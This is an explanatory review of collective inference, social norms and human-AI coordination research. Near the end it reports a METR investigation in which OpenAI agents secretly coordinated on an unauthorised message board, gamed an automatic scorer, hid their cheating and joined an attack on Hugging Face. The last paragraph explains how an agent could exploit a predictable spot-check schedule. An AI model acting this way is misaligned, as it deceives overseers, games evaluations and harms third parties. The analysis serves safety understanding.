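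In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) simulated schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each fish swam more slowly where it was darker and steered by its neighbours. No fish estimated the direction in which the water got darker, but larger schools spent more time in dark water. This effect was weaker when Heins removed the attraction and alignment between fish.

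If one of two neighbouring fish swims more slowly, the water on its side is probably darker. Heins combined such differences across a school into one belief about the direction of the darkness, using the precision-weighted sum from federated inference. He scored how well this direction matched the true one at the school's centre, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The score was 0.97 for 64 fish but 0.54 for 256, since the direction can vary a lot across a large school. The belief also became overconfident. In schools of 128, its squared error averaged about three times what its uncertainty implied. Neighbouring fish sense much the same light, so their evidence overlaps, and Heins's correction for this was not enough.

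Heins calculated this belief from the fish's speeds, so it remains unclear whether the school itself has it. He proposes testing this more directly by identifying some physical quantity in the school and checking that it changes as the belief should.

*As One and Many* describes a method for modelling a group as a single agent using only the group's behaviour. Groups of 4 to 100 agents played a gambling machine with three arms. One arm gave the usually preferred result 80% of the time, and the others gave it 20% of the time. The members voted, and the group chose each arm with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The researchers then fitted a single-agent model to the group's choices and estimated that agent's action precision, which is how consistently it takes the option it considers best.

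When the members were identical, the group had the same precision as each of them. When the group always took the most popular arm, its precision was much higher and rose with the number of members. For example, suppose each of 100 members independently chooses the best arm 60% of the time. A group that picks each arm with probability equal to its share of the votes also chooses the best arm 60% of the time, while a group that follows the largest share chooses it almost always. All the members relied on a single agent to pass them each result. The researchers suggest that later versions could include agents with reasons to be untruthful, and such an agent could mislead the whole group if it were the one passing on the results.

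When the members had conflicting preferences, the group's estimated precision fell sharply. Even if each member knew exactly what it wanted, the group behaved like a single hesitant agent. The method uses only the group's behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent with no preferences would look the same as one that chooses almost at random. A group whose members disagree about what they want could therefore look like one whose members are unsure how to get it, although sharing beliefs would help only the second group.

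## Shared expectations, culture and the origin of social norms

The simulated ants found food by following a scent that other ants had left. People also follow traces left by others, and those traces can outlast the people who made them. Researchers in active inference use footpaths to explain how a group could pass on its expectations. Someone who crosses a field to reach a gate flattens the grass a little, which makes the same line slightly easier for the next person. After a few years there may be a bare path that strangers follow without knowing who made it.

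### Organisms that change their surroundings

Niche construction occurs when organisms alter the environment they and others live in, as earthworms do when they change the soil. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) describes its effects on two timescales. Within a lifetime, the altered surroundings affect what the young learn, so a child who grows up beside a path to a gate soon knows the way. Over many generations, the altered surroundings can also affect which inherited traits help an organism survive.

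Critics accept that organisms do this but deny that it is an evolutionary process comparable to natural selection. Selection systematically keeps traits that help an organism reproduce, whereas a change to the environment may help or harm the organism. Richard Dawkins argued that a beaver's dam can favour the genes for building dams because it helps the builder's own descendants, but that most effects of organisms on their surroundings are by-products.

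Constant and colleagues reply that the changes are not random, because organisms act on their expectations. The grass wears away along the route that walkers expect to take to the gate. They also point out that a Markov blanket is symmetric, so a walker's actions are also inputs to the field. With these labels swapped, the same equations describe the field as inferring what the walkers expect. The sum of the two free energies then measures how well the walkers and the field fit each other.

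The relabelling is mathematically sound, but a field has no preferences and gains nothing from a good fit. *Extended active inference* says, more cautiously, that the surroundings will "look as if" they learn. A good fit may not help the walkers either, since a path that is easy to follow can still lead to a bog.

The best evidence in the 2018 paper comes from bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil, which crack palm nuts with stones. Adults leave hammer stones, bits of shell and oily stains on the anvils. These traces last for years and draw young monkeys back to practise, which they need to do because they can't learn the skill just by watching adults. The simulated child among the lookouts, by contrast, learned its parents' code only while others were calling. The monkeys show that traces can help animals learn, but nobody has measured the monkeys' free energy. Constant and colleagues acknowledge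 that their account still needs field tests and leaves out the harmful feedback that niche construction can cause. They also speculate that a trace that attracts too much attention becomes maladaptive, because the organisms and their surroundings stop adjusting to each other.

### A simulated path

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) simulates how an agent wears a path. The agent has to cross a grid of 64 squares to a target and prefers to avoid closed squares. It sees only whether the square it is on is open or closed, and it plans one move ahead. It counts its open and closed observations for each square. The ground has counts too, and each visit adds one to a square's "open" count, just as walking through long grass makes it easier to walk through.

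Suppose a square starts with a count of 1/8 for open and 1 for closed. A single visit raises the chance of finding it open from 11% to 53%. If the closed count starts at 16, four visits raise the chance only from 1% to about 20%. The agent's starting counts work in the same way and determine how quickly it changes its mind. Bruineberg and colleagues varied both:

| | Ground that changes easily | Ground that hardly changes |
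|---|---|---|
| Agent that learns fast | Opens a shorter route but doesn't use it, because it never returns to squares it once found closed | Learns the existing open route and has the lowest free energy of the four |
| Agent that learns slowly | Wears a direct path to the target | Finds no open route and remains mildly surprised |

The slow learner made its path by mistake. It walked straight across closed squares, and by the time it had enough evidence to conclude that they were closed, its steps had opened them. Its mistaken belief that the squares were open had become true, and anyone who later used the path would benefit.

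But nobody uses it later, because the simulation has only one agent, whose preferences never change. The simulation therefore shows how behaviour leaves a lasting trace, but not how newcomers learn from one. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that a stubborn agent among several could force more flexible ones to adapt to it, but they did not test this.

Albarracin and Pitliya go further and describe a path in a park as engraving shared beliefs in the environment. But a path shows only where people have walked. They may have had different destinations and purposes, and they need to agree only that the ground was passable.

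### Letting the cue decide

Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, ask how people conform so easily. A regime of expectations is the set of expectations typical of a cultural group, which its members consult, usually without noticing, to judge what one does in a given situation. Working out what others would expect of you, and what they would think you expected of them, takes a lot of computation. A cue such as a red light makes this unnecessary, and people may stop at one even when they are alone at four in the morning.

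Ordinary planning also takes a lot of computation. A walker with five possible moves who plans six steps ahead has 15,625 plans to compare, each with its own expected free energy. On a worn path she needs to consider only one. Constant and colleagues say that the surroundings have "cached" the value of the plan, because earlier walkers have already done the exploring. They call the value that an action gets from a cue like the path its deontic value. Following the cue is a form of conformity, and it leaves another trace that strengthens the cue for the next person.

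Conformity is therefore a sensible strategy for a newcomer who knows less than the people who left the cues. But someone who follows a worn path saves effort by not checking whether it is still useful. If the gate at its end has been locked since last year, visitors will keep following the path and wearing it deeper. A false path would also mislead the people who relied most on cues, as a false scent trail would mislead ants.

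People also conform for different reasons. *Neurophysiological correlates of interpersonal discrepancy and social adjustment* contrasts two classic views from social psychology. Solomon Asch thought people conform because they dislike deviating from a norm, while Muzafer Sherif thought they conform to judge more precisely. A walker who follows the path for information will leave it when she sees a better route, but one who follows it to avoid standing out will stay.

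### Thinking through other minds

*Thinking through other minds* (Veissière, Constant and colleagues, 2019) extends this into a general theory of how people acquire culture. People learn habits and norms by taking part in a group's practices, which direct their attention to what the group considers important. They learn mainly from information about other people's expectations. On this theory, a child learns to keep to the path by coming to see it as where people expect one another to walk.

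In *Enculturation without TTOM and Bayesianism without FEP*, one of 29 commentaries published with the article, Fortier-Davy (2020) uses cross-cultural evidence to argue that people acquire much of their culture without thinking through other minds. The path seems to be an example, since a child can learn to follow it just because the grass is short, with no idea of what others expect. Fortier-Davy also disputes the claim that people try to minimise entropy, roughly the long-run average of their surprise. He would keep Bayesian models as descriptions of how people learn, but drop the claim that they learn optimally.

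Another commentator objected that "thinking through other minds" refers both to something people do and to a particular theory of how they do it. Evidence that people infer others' expectations would therefore not show that they do so by minimising free energy. Others wanted the theory to cover animal cultures, or called for more empirical and computational study of social interaction itself.

In their reply, *TTOM in action* (2020), Veissière and colleagues say they aim both to build one model of the main features of cultural learning and to show how tools developed for brain dynamics can apply to societies. The second aim is a research programme, and one can judge it only by the models it produces.

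### Culture as synchrony of beliefs

*Small steps for mankind* reports one such model, in which culture is transmitted when people's beliefs converge in conversation, rather than when people simply copy ideas to one another like a virus.

The researchers began with two agents that held opposite views and talked for 18 steps. Each agent kept its own view when both gave low precision to what the other said, and their beliefs converged when both gave it high precision. This follows from the meaning of precision. The researchers state that they assume the agents have the similar models that synchrony requires.

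In the larger simulation, 49 of the 50 agents leaned towards an established idea with varying firmness, while one held the opposite idea and never changed its view. Each day, every agent chose a partner, and the two shared their degree of support, from 0 to 1, and a sign of how they felt. Agents preferred partners who shared their view, but also gained information by visiting those whose views they didn't know. Some agents had a strong preference for agreement, or confirmation bias, and the rest had a weak one.

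The new idea spread from the lone dissenter, and the population split into two camps of roughly equal size. Most agents ended up with the new idea when only 15% of them had a strong confirmation bias, and most kept the old one when 85% did. The researchers attribute this to curious agents seeking out unfamiliar opinions and then popularising them.

The split owes something to the rule for changing one's mind. After a meeting, an agent's new belief is, apart from rescaling,

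$$\ln x'=\ln x+\gamma_{\text{self}}\ln o_{\text{self}}+\gamma_{\text{other}}\ln o_{\text{other}}$$

where x is its old belief, the o terms are what it and its partner said, and each γ is the weight it gives to the speaker. The agent therefore counts its own words as evidence for its own opinion. Two agents that already agree can become more certain with each meeting without learning anything, like the robots with failed sensors that kept exchanging posteriors.

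The researchers show one run for each setting. They compare the even split with the British vote on Brexit, but the resemblance is very loose. The idea in the model has no content, so neither camp can be right. The title is also an overstatement. Cumulative culture usually means that each generation improves on what it inherits, as with tools, but here agents pass on a single yes-or-no opinion and nothing accumulates.

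### What people do and what they ought to do

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems. Suppose there are two equally short routes across a field, one to the left of an oak and one to the right. Everyone would rather walk where others walk, because the grass there is shorter. If everyone goes left, expects the others to go left, and prefers to go left as long as they do, then going left is a convention. Going right would have worked equally well. Shared expectations are enough to keep a convention going, so a common model helps most with coordination problems.

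The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in 2006 that a social norm needs more than the expectation that others will follow it. Suppose a village has a rule that people walk round the edge of a sown field. A villager who expects everyone else to go round would still save two minutes by cutting across, so that expectation gives her no selfish reason to follow the rule. According to Bicchieri, people follow a norm because they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't.

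What we expect people to do can differ from what we think they should do. If half the village cuts across the field at night, a bare path will appear in the crop. Anyone who sees it can correctly predict that people walk there, even though everyone, including those who made it, thinks they shouldn't. *Regimes of Expectations* treats the two expectations as the same. Constant and colleagues define deontic value by expectations about "what one should do", and then restate this as the action a typical agent would most probably perform. On that definition, the path would make trespassing the right thing to do. Their red-light example has the same problem, because even if most drivers ignored the light at four in the morning, the law would still require them to stop.

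Some norms are stable, expected by everyone and harmful. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that Chinese families kept binding their daughters' feet because a daughter with natural feet could not marry well. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 units to a family and the girl's pain and injury subtract 4. The family will bind her feet as long as it expects more than 40% of suitable husbands' families to insist on it. Even if families predicted one another perfectly, none could stop alone without harming its daughter's marriage prospects. Mackie credits the end of the practice partly to associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledges worked because many families made them together, which changed what each family could expect of the others.

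Sharing beliefs can undermine a norm that rests on a mistaken belief about what others think. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students at Princeton were on average less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be. Such students may go along with a custom because each wrongly thinks the others approve. If they told each other how they felt, the custom would lose some of its support. But each has a reason to keep quiet, since being the first to admit discomfort is embarrassing if the others really do approve.

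### Conventions among language-model agents

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents would form conventions on their own. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

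Each group settled on a single name, although no agent could see the whole group and nobody was in charge. These shared names are conventions in Lewis's sense, since any name would have worked and each agent did best by matching the others. They aren't norms in Bicchieri's sense, because the scoring rewarded every agent for matching and no agent lost anything by adopting one name rather than another. The experiment therefore does not show how agents would handle a harmful custom.

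Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. A small difference in how agents respond to a mismatch could cause this. Suppose agents start with names A and B equally often, but after a mismatch those that said B switch 60% of the time and those that said A switch 50% of the time. Each mismatch then adds 0.1 A-users on average, and the group drifts towards A. A developer who tested only each agent's first choice would miss this bias.

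Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. When there were enough of them, the group abandoned its established convention, and the number needed depended on the language model. A simple calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the ordinary agents in a large group say whichever of two names most of their last five partners used. If 10% of the group is committed to the new name, only about 11% ends up using it. Everyone switches once the committed share exceeds about 16.5%. In a similar experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in 2018, people switched when the committed minority reached about a quarter of the group.

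In *Small steps for mankind*, one dissenter among 50 agents won over about half of the group. Majority rule would have limited its influence, but these agents added up opinions and sought out unfamiliar ones. How easily a few agents can change a group's conventions therefore depends on how the others learn. In the naming game, committed agents could change the convention without deceiving anyone, because agents rewarded for matching will adopt any name they meet often enough.

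## Making AI agents and people predictable to each other

A group of AI agents can settle on a convention that works well for its members but confuses the people around them. Mutual predictability means that people can predict what the agents will do and the agents can predict what people will do. Either can exist without the other. Passengers know where a driverless airport train will stop, but the train has no model of the passengers. A music service may predict which song a listener will skip, while the listener can't guess what it will play next.

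In their white paper, Friston and colleagues expect mutual predictability to support cooperation because other agents cause much of what each agent observes, so agents that can predict one another live in a more predictable world. Predicting one another also reduces the need to communicate. For example, two people carrying a table through a doorway needn't discuss each step if each knows how the other will turn. An AI system could also learn to predict people by asking them questions, and Friston and colleagues would consider it a step towards genuine intelligence if AI systems began to do this on their own initiative.

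The white paper contains no experiments with people. Most of the evidence comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward.

### Predictable movement and legible movement

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and predictability of robot motion*, distinguished two easily confused properties of movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the movement.

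Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups. They stand 60 centimetres ahead of its hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. An onlooker who expects efficient movement will favour the cup that the hand is closer to. Since both cups are equally far from the starting point, a simple version of the inference is

$$P(\text{cup}\mid\text{movement so far})\;\propto\;e^{-\beta d}$$

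where d is the distance the hand still has to travel to that cup, and β sets how strictly the onlooker expects efficiency. The table uses a β of 0.3 per centimetre. It compares a straight reach for the right-hand cup with one that swings 10 centimetres further to the right at the halfway point.

| How far forward the hand has moved | Onlooker's confidence in the right-hand cup, straight reach | Confidence with the swing |
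|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 58% | 72% |
| 30 cm | 72% | 93% |

An onlooker is as confident about which cup the robot is reaching for after 15 centimetres of the swing as after 30 centimetres of the straight reach. But someone who already knew which cup it was reaching for would find the swing odd, so the more legible movement is less predictable. A much wider swing would not be legible either, because the onlooker would start to wonder whether the robot was reaching for something else on the right.

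In the maze simulated by Maisto and colleagues, the leaders moved legibly when they took the long route. A person who didn't expect efficient movement would interpret the robot arm's swing differently.

### Agents that have practised only with themselves

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, so its partner has exactly its own habits. This method had produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, but *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explained why that success may not carry over to cooperation. An opponent who plays worse than expected can only help the agent, but a teammate who does so hurts it. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a branch of a game that yields a reward of 8 if its partner also plays perfectly, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

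To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Others practised with a rough model of a human player, fitted to recordings of people playing together, about 16 games for each kitchen.

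The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated human. Then 60 people recruited online each played with one kind of agent. The agents that had practised with the human model did better than the other two kinds in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the better of those kinds in the rest.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained by self-play expected everyone to circle in a particular direction for each part of the job. People had no such habit, so agent and human kept colliding until the human gave way. The agents also predicted people's moves badly because they expected a partner like themselves. People predicted the agents' moves better because they learned some of the agents' habits as they played.

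These agents have no explicit generative model, but two copies of the same agent share as much as any two agents can. Their results suggest that a shared model helps only with partners who share it.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a partner one has never met. In 2025 and 2026, several groups found ways to improve it without using recordings of people.

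In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train an agent with partners that avoid certain situations. For example, a partner loses points whenever it comes near one part of a kitchen, so it has to find another way to do the job. By practising with many such partners and with copies of itself, the main agent learns to fit in with different ways of working.

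In one test, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and agents from separate training runs may settle on different ones. The table compares how each agent scores with copies of itself and with partners from a separate run of the same method. The other test is a kitchen from *Overcooked* in which players can pass onions across a counter.

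| Training method | Destinations, with copies | Destinations, with strangers | Kitchen, with copies | Kitchen, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 | 158 | 32 |
| Partners from many runs and stages of training | 987 | 236 | 103 | 107 |
| Self-play across many different kitchens | not tested | not tested | 82 | 52 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 246 | 168 |

Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play one-minute games. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, collided with people least often per delivery, and got the best ratings for smooth collaboration. The researchers tuned their own method's settings for each environment, which may have widened its lead.

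The agent does not need an accurate model of any particular person. In the kitchen from the table, experience with many kinds of partner helped it far more than predicting the partner's next action. Its score with strangers fell from 168 to 142 when Kang and colleagues removed the prediction component, and to 38 when they removed the varied partners.

The third method in the table keeps self-play but varies the kitchens (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025). Jha, Carvalho and colleagues report that their agents cooperated with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this might work, because an agent that has to cope with any kitchen may be forced to learn more general habits.

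Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded in *OvercookedV2* that self-play agents fail in the standard game mostly because unfamiliar partners lead them into positions they never saw in training. An agent does badly in those positions even if it understands partners well in general. Gessler and colleagues consider the game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination and built a new version in which experience of every position isn't enough. Some of its tasks require partners to work out a code while they play. Kang and colleagues used the older version, so their results with people show that their agents are robust but are weaker evidence that the agents understand their partners.

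A team may also score well without cooperating much. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 people to play *Overcooked* with agents from four earlier training methods. They counted how often one player did something that the other could build on, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the other to collect. The agents failed to build on 70% to 98% of people's actions of this kind in a kitchen where either player could make soup alone, and 37% to 41% in a kitchen where neither could.

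The score correlated strongly with the amount of cooperation where cooperation was necessary (0.81) but only weakly where it was optional (0.19). When cooperation is optional, people can make up for an unhelpful partner by doing more themselves. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for cooperative moves as well as for soups, and cooperation rose during training without lowering the score.

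### Deciding who goes first

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which players' interests partly conflict, unlike in *Overcooked*, where players share a goal. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross the same junction first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and the car's player loses a further 100 while the pedestrian's player loses a further 150.

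Yang and colleagues studied 3,456 encounters among 96 people, each lasting about six seconds, to find what distinguished the good ones. They trained a neural network to forecast whether the car would cross first, the pedestrian would cross first, or they would collide, and measured the forecast's uncertainty as entropy. Entropy is 1.58 bits if all three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 bits if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. It fell early in the encounters with the highest scores, but stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

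Entropy measures only how certain the outcome is, so a guaranteed collision would score as well as a guaranteed crossing. Yang and colleagues therefore added two other principles. One player should claim priority while the other yields, and the player better placed to go first should claim it.

Yang and colleagues put all three principles into the instructions of five small language models. The models were too slow to play against people directly, so they trained a fast program to imitate one of them. When this program played with a human, the pair's total score was nearly four times that of pairs with a version that lacked the principles, and 43% higher than that of two humans. The human partners also did well, averaging 68 points. But pairs with another version, instructed to put avoiding collisions above going first, came within about a tenth of the same total. Much of the fourfold gain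 may therefore come from avoiding a few heavily penalized collisions.

The principle about who is better placed mattered most when a program was paired with an identical copy. Without it, nothing determined which copy should yield, as with the two identical robots that both wanted one charger, and the copies consistently scored lower.

### What predictability costs

Being understood takes more effort than the task alone requires. The robot arm's swing lengthens its path to the cup by about 3 centimetres, or 5%. The extra movement is worthwhile if a colleague needs to know early which cup to leave alone, but not if the colleague already knows or nobody is watching.

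A robot that always takes the expected route will never find a better one. Suppose an unexplored corridor has a one in five chance of saving 30 seconds per trip, and trying it once takes 40 seconds. Over the next 100 trips, the trial would save an expected 600 seconds, but it would surprise anyone who relied on the robot's usual route. Announcing the trial would avoid most of that surprise. Announcements work less well when the value lies in the surprise itself. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that many commentators took for a mistake and later admired. A program that made only expected moves would not have played it. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that sharing beliefs "limits variety", but they give no rule for how much variety to keep.

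Predictable agents are also easier to exploit. In the junction game, a pedestrian who knows that the car will always brake can walk on without changing speed and collect 100 points, while the car's player gets 50 at most. The language models instructed to avoid collisions above all were significantly less likely than people to cross first. If the car sometimes refused to brake, pedestrians would take more care, but some would guess wrong and be hit. The caring agents that kept cooperating with a partner that always defected could be exploited in the same way.

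To predict what a particular person will do, an agent needs data about that person. Carroll and colleagues used recordings of a few dozen players to build a rough model of a typical one. They suggest fitting several models and choosing whichever best matches a given person, which requires observing that person. A household robot that has coffee ready when its owner gets up would need weeks of records of when she sleeps, and a burglar could use the same records to find out when she is away. Friston and colleagues ask who would hold power in a network of agents that share what they know. They expect that society will need regulation and ethical norms as well as technical measures.

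People may be pressured to behave more predictably, because a worker's habits are often easier to change than a robot's. In one cramped kitchen, players could avoid trouble only by learning to stay off the only route a self-play agent would take.

### Agents that were predictable to each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. It counted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The people responsible for the agents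 did not know this was happening.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they worked together to try to find a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. They developed conventions for claiming work and calling a halt. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. METR concludes that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

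Most of the activity in the attack came from a single internal OpenAI model, so the agents were nearly copies of one another, and they had much the same objective. Self-play agents coordinate well under these conditions, though METR did not test whether the agents' similarity explained their coordination. The agents may also have had practice coordinating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

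Not all of the agents' shared beliefs were true. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers. This belief spread through the group and led hundreds of agents to work on getting around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented.

The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but according to Greenblatt they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. People can therefore fail to predict a group of agents even when the agents aren't trying to mislead them, simply because the people don't know about the channel the agents are using to talk.

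The investigation has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable.

### Whether a predictable agent is a safe one

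Predictability helps with safety because people can prepare for what they expect. A forklift that always uses the same lane is safer to walk near than one that wanders. But knowing that a forklift never stops at crossings protects people only if they can get out of its way or switch it off. A predictable agent can also be harmful, like a program that reliably sends customers' addresses to anyone who asks.

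Forecasts that are usually right may miss the cases that matter. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board. Someone who predicted for each agent that it would not use the board would have been right at least 94% of the time, but those predictions would have given no warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

For safety, people mainly need to predict the outcome of an agent's behavior, rather than each action. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Similarly, the path of a robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction at random is hard to predict, but its owner knows that it will stay on the floor and do no more harm than knock over a vase. As with the vacuum cleaner, people may be able to predict the outcome by limiting what an agent can do, without understanding how it chooses its actions.

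An agent that can predict people can be harder to supervise, because spot checks deter only an agent that can't predict them. Suppose a supervisor reads one in ten of an agent's records. If she always reads every tenth one, an agent that has noticed the pattern can break a rule in the other nine without risk. If she chooses at random and the agent breaks the rule in 20 records, it has only a 12% chance of escaping notice.
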